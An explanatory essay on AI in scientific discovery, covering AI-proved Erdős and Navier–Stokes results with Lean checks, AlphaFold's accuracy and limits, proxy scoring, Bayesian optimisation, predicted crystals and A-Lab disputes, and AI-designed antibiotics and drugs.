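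Problem 1 shows how this differs from program search. Any selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is only 7. Erdős asked whether the largest member N of a set of n such numbers could become arbitrarily small compared with 2ⁿ, and he conjectured that it could not. The best construction known had reached about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that for every ε > 0 there are sets with

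$$N \le \varepsilon\, 2^n$$

The model used matrices whose determinants approach zero to build an argument covering infinitely many sets. A program like FunSearch could score individual sets by N/2ⁿ, but no finite list of sets would settle the question.

Problem 74 concerns how many colours a graph needs so that no edge joins points of the same colour. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if deleting very few edges from any finite part made that part bipartite. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the number of deletions grows slowly enough with the size of the part. The proof had to cover every such graph, although Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls the result a counterexample. AlphaEvolve mostly finds examples, so it could seldom attempt results like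 this.

The model also reached the same answer in more than one way. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six solutions to problem 74 contained three distinct arguments.

They caution that solving an open problem does not guarantee a significant new idea, since a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. However, the scores may understate what the models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI notes that the proof was 18 pages long, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

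The benchmark's early scores soon looked outdated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many in work OpenAI released that month.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made a question about them one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The problem is to determine whether the equations always have smooth solutions, or whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official problem allows.

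OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that staff began after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. They gave groups of AI agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, and assigned different groups to proving and disproving Navier–Stokes. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. Lean could check only finished proofs, so people and models had to estimate which unfinished ideas were promising. These estimates replaced the graded score that FunSearch needs, and nobody had to turn them into a formula beforehand.

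A group with about 10,000 agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check it in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars.

The proof relied heavily on earlier work by human mathematicians. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows, or "layers", into one with a singularity. Their method required an outside force that was not smooth, so it did not solve the official problem. According to Quanta Magazine, the AI work's contribution appears to have been finding a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

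It is harder to assess whether OpenAI also benefited from the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

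According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But if the arguments differ, the Lean check does not verify the one in the paper, which mathematicians would read for its ideas.

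### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. A success rate cannot be calculated from these figures, because one family can contain several results and the company chose which results to publish.

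OpenAI says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The company did not publish the prompts, and the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model to repeat the results.

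Many but not all of the proofs have Lean versions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports OpenAI's warning that the unformalised results could contain problems. It also notes that two prominent results, on the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the standard procedure.

Engadget reports that a new advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the group's own statement, paraphrased in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), that publication was the start of a process and people still needed time to understand the work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports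 that OpenAI set up the group to advise on how companies present such results, and that OpenAI has promised more Lean versions.

Experts had already criticized an earlier batch of ten results. According to Scientific American, they thought two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper citation. This weakens the claim that the ideas were new, though it doesn't make the proofs wrong.

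### Later claims and outside checks

Outside experts have examined one of OpenAI's later claims more closely. On 26 October, the company said a model had solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had convened, said on 10 November that they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. The physicists published about a million lines of code but withheld the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

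Ten days later, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) says Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he could not yet explain. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Sutherland and at least three other mathematicians successfully ran the computer check.

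Reports differ on what that establishes. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says specialists have certified the proof, but the newspaper's other article says nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Running the code successfully would not confirm this. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed to have proved a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations without any outside force, but they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it.

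### New definitions, concepts and questions

A model has more freedom in writing a Lean proof than in writing FunSearch's single function. Comparator fixes the statement and the definitions it relies on, but the model can add its own definitions and lemmas. Finding these can be a large part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Litt, who says that in his own work "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" is often much harder than proving them. A system can therefore extend its vocabulary while working on a fixed question, but closing Cao and Yang's vocabulary gap would take a concept that is useful well beyond one proof.

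Lean cannot distinguish a definition that could open up a whole field from one that helps only once, because it accepts both. The Erdős benchmark also gives no credit for some achievements that mathematicians value, such as showing that a conjecture implies a famous unsolved problem, even though experts might regard that as a final answer to the conjecture.

People also supplied the main question in all these cases. The models must have generated many smaller questions along the way, but these were steps toward answering the main one. Adamczewski and Bloom make the same distinction when they say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them.

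There seems to be no well-documented case yet of mathematicians taking up a concept or question that a model introduced. The closest is the unit-distance disproof, which OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says has already inspired further work. That is the company's own account, and later work can use a result or method without adopting a new concept. For problem 1, the more natural formulation came from a person, Bloom, who recast the model's matrix argument in terms of lattices (regular grids of points).

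This is weak evidence that the models cannot invent useful concepts. Most of the proofs are only weeks or months old, and mathematicians are unlikely to adopt an idea from a proof they do not yet understand.

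## AlphaFold as a test of discovery without self-set goals

Biologists have had far longer to test AlphaFold's results than mathematicians have had to study these proofs. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in a blind contest in 2020, and researchers have since compared its predictions with thousands of measured structures. People chose the problem, the training data and the measure of error, and the system could not change any of them. If its predictions count as discoveries, it made them without setting its own goals.

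### A question with measurable answers

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein can do. Reading the sequence of amino acids is fairly easy, but measuring the shape is hard. Jumper and colleagues note that laboratories had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. Predicting the shape from the sequence had been an open problem for more than 50 years.

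The problem suited a fixed objective because scientists could treat each sequence as having one correct structure, which an experiment could reveal. The Protein Data Bank supplied known structures for training, and a contest called CASP provided an outside test. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* dates the contest to 1994. Before then, researchers had usually tested their methods on structures that were already public. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this could bias the predictions towards the known results.

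In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the contest's organisers, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), describe how it works. Every two years, they collect proteins whose structures laboratories have not yet published and send the sequences to teams, which usually have three weeks to predict the structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. In 2020, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions.

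The main score, GDT_TS, is an average of four percentages:

$$\mathrm{GDT} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Pₙ is the percentage of amino acids whose predicted positions lie within n ångströms of the measured ones. If 80 per cent lie within 1 ångström, 90 per cent within 2, 96 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 91.5. A score above 50 usually means the overall fold is right. The measured positions contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would rarely score 100, and the organisers treat scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment.

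### From aligned sequences to atoms

AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on evidence from evolution. Related proteins in different species tend to keep the same shape even as their sequences change. If two amino acids touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so positions that vary together are probably close in space. AlphaFold searches databases for relatives of the target protein and lines up their sequences in a grid, with one protein per row and one position per column. It can also use the known structures of a few relatives as templates.

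The network then builds a second grid, the pair representation, which has an entry for every pair of amino acids. Each entry holds numbers that describe how the two are related in space. Forty-eight successive blocks pass information back and forth between the two grids. Their design reflects the fact that distances have to fit together. For any three amino acids A, B and C,

$$d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$$

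If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. The engineers made each update to one pair use the entries for the other two sides of a triangle, but they did not impose the distance limit as a strict rule.

Next, the structure module turns the grids into coordinates. It treats every amino acid as a rigid piece that can move and turn freely. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves them into place over several steps. Neighbours in the chain may separate during these steps, which lets the module adjust every part of the protein at once. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network to refine it further.

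In training, the main loss compares the predicted atoms with the measured ones. It lines up the two structures on one amino acid, measures how far apart the matching atoms are, and repeats this for every amino acid. If xᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ and yᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ are the predicted and measured positions of atom i after the k-th alignment, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\min\big(\lVert x_i^{(k)} - y_i^{(k)}\rVert,\; c\big)$$

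for K alignments and M atoms. The cap c stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating the total. The loss also penalises mirror images, which a comparison of the distances between atoms would miss, because a structure and its reflection have the same distances.

AlphaFold also learns to predict its own error for each amino acid. This produces a confidence score called pLDDT, which runs from 0 to 100.

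The researchers first trained a network on structures released by April 2018. They used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and measured structures. Three-quarters of the new network's training examples were predictions, so the system generated much of its own training material, as in self-play. But Jumper and colleagues report that training on measured structures alone already gave high accuracy, and that adding the predictions improved it further.

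AlphaFold's loss could score a predicted structure only if a laboratory had already measured the real one, whereas FunSearch's evaluator could score a cap set that nobody had seen before. The loss therefore couldn't score predictions for the proteins whose structures people most wanted to know, and AlphaFold had to generalise to them from its training.

The confidence score can partly fill this gap by acting as a proxy evaluator. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains that the team made five predictions for each protein and ranked them by confidence. For a coronavirus protein called ORF8, which had few known relatives, they tried several sets of related sequences and chose the set that gave the highest confidence. People ran this small search, while AlphaFold supplied both the candidates and the score.

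### Results at CASP14

AlphaFold's median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms was about a third of the next best group's. Across all atoms, including the side chains that branch off the backbone, the error was 1.5 ångströms for AlphaFold and 3.5 for the best alternative. AlphaFold's median GDT_TS was 92.4, and it scored above 90 on 58 of 92 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold as units. Another group did better on only four targets.

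AlphaFold was also accurate on proteins outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues later tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close relative among the training structures, and the median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms.

Comparing AlphaFold with experiment is harder, because when they disagree, either the prediction or the measurement could be wrong. In seven CASP14 targets, an assessor examined 105 amino acids in regions where the best predictions disagreed with the measured structure. Of these, 64 lay close to neighbouring molecules in the crystal, which may have pushed them out of their natural positions. The organisers concluded that in such places the prediction was probably closer to the protein's shape in a living cell. AlphaFold clearly outperformed every other method that experts had devised for the same task, but this does not establish that it was more accurate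 than experiment.

In the same year, CASP's participants worked together to predict the structures of ten coronavirus proteins that nobody had measured, and used a range of programs to estimate which predictions were best. Experiments later determined two of the structures, and AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Yet only one of the programs had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and only for one protein. Some of the programs gave higher scores to predictions that resembled the others, which AlphaFold's did not. Without experiments, the scientists would probably have chosen less accurate structures.

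### Whether a prediction is a discovery

Before AlphaFold, decades of experiments had produced structures covering 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*). A public database now holds AlphaFold's predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Determining them all by experiment would cost about 14 trillion dollars, at the 2009 estimate of about 70,000 dollars per structure. AlphaFold takes about a minute on one graphics processor to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids, plus time to search for related proteins.

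The 200 million predicted structures should not all be counted as discoveries. Anyone can check that a cap set has 512 points and contains no lines, but a predicted structure comes only with an estimate of its own reliability. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, recommend treating each prediction as a hypothesis to be tested by experiment. AlphaFold's confidence is very high for 73 per cent of the amino acids in the proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*, but for only 36 per cent of those in human proteins. Many of the low-confidence regions probably have no stable shape to predict.

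Several predictions have passed a demanding test in crystallography. When X-rays scatter from a crystal, the detector records their intensity but not their phase, which researchers need to reconstruct the structure. They can recover the phase with a trial model only if the model closely resembles the real protein. For three of the CASP14 proteins, experimenters could not interpret their data until they used predictions from the contest as trial models. *AlphaFold two years on* describes later cases in which AlphaFold's predictions succeeded after every model based on known structures had failed, including one protein with a previously unknown fold.

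A CASP14 prediction also helped experimenters find a mistake in a structure they had already worked out. They had matched part of the sequence to the wrong place in their data. Correcting the error depended on identifying which of two prolines, a type of amino acid, had a shape found in only about one proline in 15.

In these cases, AlphaFold gave the experimenters correct information they lacked, and their own data confirmed it. These are discoveries in an ordinary sense, though they are about particular molecules rather than general principles.

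Some scientists object that AlphaFold has not solved the protein folding problem, because it doesn't explain how a chain reaches its final shape. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that a protein needs no special route, since its energy falls steadily as it folds. They point to the many artificial proteins that fold correctly even though their designers never specified a pathway. This is a good reason to separate predicting the final structure from explaining how the protein folds, but it also confirms that AlphaFold did only the first, narrower task and left the physics unexplained.

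### Comparisons with experimental maps

Crystallographers fit their models to a map of where the electrons are in a crystal. Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with 102 high-quality maps. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, while the structures in the Protein Data Bank had an average of 0.86. Correcting the predictions for large-scale bending and misplaced domains raised their average only to 0.67.

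They had produced the maps with help from AlphaFold's predictions and without using the deposited structures, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. The result is therefore strong evidence against the suggestion that AlphaFold's predictions are generally more accurate than experimental structures.

The table shows how much the predictions differed from the deposited structures at each level of confidence. The last row compares pairs of measured structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

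| Confidence score | Median difference in ångströms | Share differing by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| Two measured structures | 0.3 | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is useful because errors grow steadily as confidence falls, but one in ten of the most confident positions was still badly wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues estimate that between 7 and 20 per cent of side chains predicted with at least moderate confidence disagreed with the data, compared with 2 to 6 per cent for pairs of measured structures. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that mattered most to biologists. Of the 733 that the original publications discussed by name, 53 (7 per cent) had side chains that clearly contradicted the maps.

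These findings are compatible with the CASP14 scores. GDT_TS gives full credit for any backbone position within 1 ångström and ignores side chains, so a prediction can score very well and still misplace the atoms that a drug molecule would touch. The metric was informative while most predictions were poor, but became less so once the best ones approached the maximum score.

### Proteins with several shapes

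The assumption that each sequence has one correct structure is sometimes false. Fold-switching proteins rearrange part of their structure, often in response to a change in the cell. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. It found that AlphaFold was a weak predictor of fold switching, and that some of its successes came from memorising structures in its training data.

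Lack of evidence does not fully explain the failures. *Fold-switching proteins*, a 2025 review, reports that AlphaFold misses alternative shapes even when related sequences contain clear signs of them. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) finds that such models still tend to produce a single dominant shape.

In CASP14, people had to notice this problem and work around it. One target was a transporter protein that can open towards the inside or the outside of a cell, but AlphaFold's first five predictions were almost identical. The researchers obtained the other shape by giving the network suitable templates and cutting the set of related sequences from 5,702 to 30. AlphaFold could produce the alternative, but its objective did not require more than one answer. This supports the complaint that a fixed objective limits what a system looks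 for, although in this case people solved the problem by changing the set-up.

### Altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. On one benchmark, it placed about 81 per cent of small molecules within 2 ångströms of the right position without being given the binding site, compared with 38 per cent for the previous best method.

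*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether such accuracy comes from having learned the physical forces involved. The researchers took an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and altered the 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place. One version replaced them all with glycine, which has almost no side chain. Another filled the site with bulky rings, and a third replaced each amino acid with one that has roughly opposite properties. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models all kept placing ATP in or near its original site.

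The glycine result is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because in the researchers' own physical simulations ATP stayed bound 42 per cent of the time after that change, compared with 61 per cent in the normal enzyme. ATP never stayed bound after the other two changes, so the predictions for those were clearly wrong, and some had overlapping atoms.

A larger test applied the same alterations to 285 complexes. AlphaFold 3's confident predictions put the molecule in its original position in 78 per cent of the normal complexes and 42 to 52 per cent of the altered ones. The alterations lowered this rate, but by much less than one would expect from the chemistry. However, nobody measured the altered proteins, and the simulations covered only a few cases.

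Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because changing a few amino acids barely alters which related sequences and templates a database search finds, so the network receives almost the same input as before. Relying on related proteins can also be an advantage. In CASP14, AlphaFold correctly arranged the side chains around a zinc ion that was not part of its input, probably because related proteins bind zinc too. This reliance works for natural proteins but fails for artificial changes that have never undergone natural selection, which matters to protein designers. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) likewise reports predicted structures that stay the same when they should physically change, along with misleading confidence scores.

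### What scientists had already built

*Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) credits AlphaFold's success partly to decades of experimental work and the gradual development of statistical methods. Results for RNA, a related type of molecule, give some idea of how much the data mattered. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that by CASP16, the 2024 contest, predictions for single proteins had stopped improving because most already matched experiment as closely as anyone could measure. For RNA, almost all predictions were poor unless a similar structure was already known, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

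RNA structure prediction was part of the same contest, with the same kind of score, and teams tried the same kind of network. The organisers think the main difference is that the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer structures for RNA than for proteins. It released only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. RNA also has different chemistry, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of data, but it suggests that a clear objective achieves little in structure prediction without enough measured structures.

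Every team in CASP14 had the same question, data and metric, so these alone do not explain AlphaFold's success. The organisers think the other teams together probably had more people and computing power than DeepMind, though they divided these among competing projects. DeepMind's new network design accounted for much of its advantage.

The fixed objective also allowed an unexpected method to win, because the contest scored only the final structures. In 2008, the organisers had added a category for refining rough predictions because they assumed that reaching atomic accuracy would require detailed modelling of physical forces. AlphaFold's accuracy suggested that this assumption was wrong.

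The history of contact prediction gives more support to people who emphasise stepping stones. In 1994, researchers proposed using related sequences to work out which amino acids touch, and CASP added a category for this two years later. From 2000 to 2014, accuracy on the most confident long-range predictions stayed at about 20 per cent, despite a huge increase in sequence data. It then rose to nearly 50 per cent in 2016 with better statistics and about 70 per cent in 2018 with deep learning, and predicted structures improved greatly as a result. A search that kept only approaches with rising scores would have dropped contact prediction long before it succeeded. The scientists kept working on it without giving up their original goal, but they had to judge for themselves that it was still worth pursuing, a kind of judgement that AlphaFold's task never required.

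## Discovery where experiments are slow and costly

AlphaFold learned from existing measurements, but people looking for a new material or medicine usually need measurements that nobody has made. When these measurements are slow or costly, they can first screen candidates with a proxy evaluator, or choose each experiment so carefully that a few hundred are enough.

### Why the best proxy scores mislead

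Suppose an engineer uses a simulator to score 100 alloys that all have a true strength of 50. The simulator's random errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 10. The highest score will be about 75 on average, and the extra 25 points will be entirely error, because choosing the highest score means choosing the alloy with the largest overestimate.

Real alloys differ, so a high score does mean something. Suppose true strengths also vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that both strengths and errors follow a normal distribution. An alloy with a score of s then has an expected true strength of

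$$50 + \frac{10^2}{10^2+10^2}\,(s-50)$$

Only half of its lead over the average is real. The table shows what happens as the search grows.

| Alloys scored | Highest score | Expected true strength of that alloy | Strength of the best alloy in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85 | 68 | 75 |
| 10,000 | 104 | 77 | 89 |
| 1,000,000 | 119 | 84 | 99 |

A larger search finds a stronger alloy, but the simulator also overestimates that alloy's strength by more. The error can be worse with real simulators, because one that badly overrates a few unusual alloys may rank them all at the top. The engineer can reduce the error by measuring some of the top candidates and correcting the simulator before using it again.

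### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation is a common way to make the most of a small number of experiments. After each one, a statistical model predicts the result of every untried experiment x as an average μ with an uncertainty σ. A formula then selects the next experiment. One popular formula is expected improvement. If f* is the best result so far, it is

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(f(x)-f^*,0)\big] = (\mu-f^*)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^*}{\sigma}$$

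Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. A result below the record counts as zero rather than a loss, so an uncertain experiment can be worth more than a predictable one.

For example, suppose the best yield of a reaction so far is 70 per cent. The model predicts that recipe A will yield 72, with an uncertainty of 2, and that recipe B will yield 68, with an uncertainty of 8. Their expected improvements are

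$$\mathrm{EI}_A = 2(0.841)+2(0.242) = 2.17, \qquad \mathrm{EI}_B = -2(0.401)+8(0.387) = 2.29$$

The chemist should therefore try B, even though its predicted yield is below the record. If B yields 75, that becomes the new record, and A's expected improvement drops to about 0.06 unless the result also changes the prediction for A. The chemist can then probably skip A.

In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool used Bayesian optimisation to direct a robot that moved around an ordinary laboratory. The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities, and found a mixture for producing hydrogen from water that was about six times as active as the mixtures it started with. People chose the ingredients and the measure of success. Because the improvement was measured against the starting mixtures, it doesn't show how well skilled chemists would have done with 688 experiments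 of their own.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

Materials scientists often use stability as a proxy for whether a laboratory can make a compound. A crystal counts as stable if it has less energy than any mixture of competing compounds with the same overall composition. The lowest energies across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull, and databases list how far each candidate lies from it.

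In 2023, Google DeepMind used a neural network called GNoME to estimate the energies of candidate crystals. The company checked the promising ones with slower quantum-mechanical calculations and trained the network on the results. The project predicted 2.2 million crystals, of which the company singled out about 380,000 as the most stable. Other laboratories had already made 736 of the predicted structures independently.

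Those 736 are good evidence that the calculations can pick out real compounds, but weaker evidence about the rest, because chemists tend to make the easier compounds first.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found little evidence that the candidates were at once novel, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in physical laboratories. Many of the candidates contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which would be impractical in most products. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the compounds that others had made. Those compounds address doubts about the predictions' credibility but not their usefulness, which GNoME's objective did not measure.

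### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is designed to make predicted compounds without human help. Software plans the recipes, and robots mix powders, heat them and measure how the product scatters X-rays. Chemistry World reports that the lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days. Its developers claimed to have made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

Software also had to decide from the X-ray pattern whether each attempt had worked, and critics focused on this step. A calculation normally predicts an ordered crystal, in which each element has its own sites, but in a real sample two elements may share the same sites at random. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined A-Lab's data and concluded that none of the compounds was new (recounted in Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*).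 About two-thirds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and chemists had already reported most of the others.

In an *Author Correction*, A-Lab's developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, explain that "new" meant new to their prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They then analysed the remaining 40 claimed successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. The corrected success rate is therefore 63 per cent (36 out of 57) instead of 71 per cent.

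The correction does not settle the dispute because A-Lab's developers, as Di Gianluca and colleagues note, count partly disordered versions of a target as successes. A-Lab can probably make many of the materials it is given as targets, but its results do not show that it discovered a new material.

The same laboratory has since studied the temperature at which pairs of solid ingredients start to react. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026) describes 1,035 samples. The robots failed to recover 26 of them as powder, and the researchers excluded another nine because the X-ray analysis was poor. Software again identified the products, but this time human experts checked the results.

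### Thirty-four compounds from the databases

Di Gianluca and colleagues tested the databases by trying to make 34 compounds that at least one database listed as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some samples for a week at 1,000 °C. They counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

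| Outcome | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| Predicted stable structure | 6 |
| A different, less stable ordered structure | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Separation into other compounds or elements | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Three of the six in the first row were new compounds, two were already known, and one was a close relative of a known compound. The success rate was therefore 3 in 34, or about 9 per cent.

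A rough calculation suggests why disorder was so common. The databases' energies describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but at high temperatures random mixing lowers a material's free energy. In Hf₂MoIr, a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, half of the atoms are molybdenum or iridium. If these share their sites at random, the free energy at 1,000 °C falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,k_B T \ln 2 \approx 38\ \text{meV per atom}$$

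Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero, and a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt. One database predicted that the ordered crystal was stable by only 12 meV per atom. Atoms rarely mix perfectly at random, so the real benefit of mixing may be smaller, but an effect of this size could easily overturn the prediction. In the experiment, hafnium stayed partly on its own sites, while molybdenum and iridium mixed.

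A better proxy could catch many of these cases with little effort. Another model, which uses only a compound's chemical formula, gave nine of the ten disordered targets in the table at least a 51 per cent chance of disorder, and gave the three new compounds at most 20 per cent. But it also gave a low chance of disorder to nine of the eleven targets that separated into other substances, so screening for disorder would have missed most of them.

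Knowledge of the chemistry seems to matter a good deal. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project that searched only one family of compounds, whose stability chemists understand well. Its researchers made 15 of the 16 compounds they attempted, all at new compositions. Another group used a similar method on sulfides and selenides and made none of the 15 they attempted. The experiments differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that where people choose to search can matter more than how many candidates they consider.

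Programs that generate crystals, like programs that rank them, can present known compounds as new. Microsoft's MatterGen proposed TaCr₂O₆ as a new compound, and a laboratory made it in disordered form. Juelsholt argues in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that the compound was already known and was in MatterGen's training data. Chemists first made the disordered form in 1971.

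### From halicin to generated antibiotics

The first test of a possible antibiotic is fairly easy compared with identifying a new crystal, because researchers can add the compound to a dish of bacteria and measure whether they grow. In 2020, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules tested this way, about 5 per cent of which had stopped *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked about 6,000 existing compounds, many of them drugs or former drug candidates, by how likely they were to do the same. Of the 99 highest-ranked compounds that the team tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with 2 of the 63 lowest-ranked.

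One of the 51 was halicin, which researchers had once studied as a treatment for diabetes. Its structure differed from those of existing antibiotics, and it killed many drug-resistant bacteria and cured infections in mice. Experts had access to the compound but had overlooked this use. The objective was simple, and the network helped by ranking compounds well enough that testing 99 of them was worthwhile.

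Five years later, the same laboratory used generative models to design new molecules. One search started from a chemical fragment that looked promising against gonorrhoea. The other search, for molecules that would work against *Staphylococcus aureus*, did not require any particular fragment.

| Stage | Gonorrhoea | *S. aureus* |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules generated | About 7 million | More than 29 million |
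| Candidates shortlisted for synthesis | 80 | About 90 |
| Molecules made and tested | 2 | 22 |
| Molecules that worked in a dish | 1 | 6 |

The best molecule from each search also treated infected mice. Seven successes from 24 molecules is a high rate for new designs, but the researchers did not compare it with what medicinal chemists could have achieved with 24 attempts. In the gonorrhoea search, the main bottleneck was making the molecules. Suppliers could produce only 2 of the 80 on the shortlist, so a faster test of whether a molecule kills bacteria would have made little difference.

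### The rentosertib trial

Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company's software proposed both the molecule and its target, an enzyme called TNIK. Insilico says that chemists made fewer than 80 molecules before choosing a candidate, a small number for a drug project.

In the phase 2a trial, published in 2025, 71 patients in China received either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The primary endpoint was safety, measured by the share of patients who had at least one adverse event during treatment. That share was 83 per cent on the highest daily dose and 71 per cent on the placebo.

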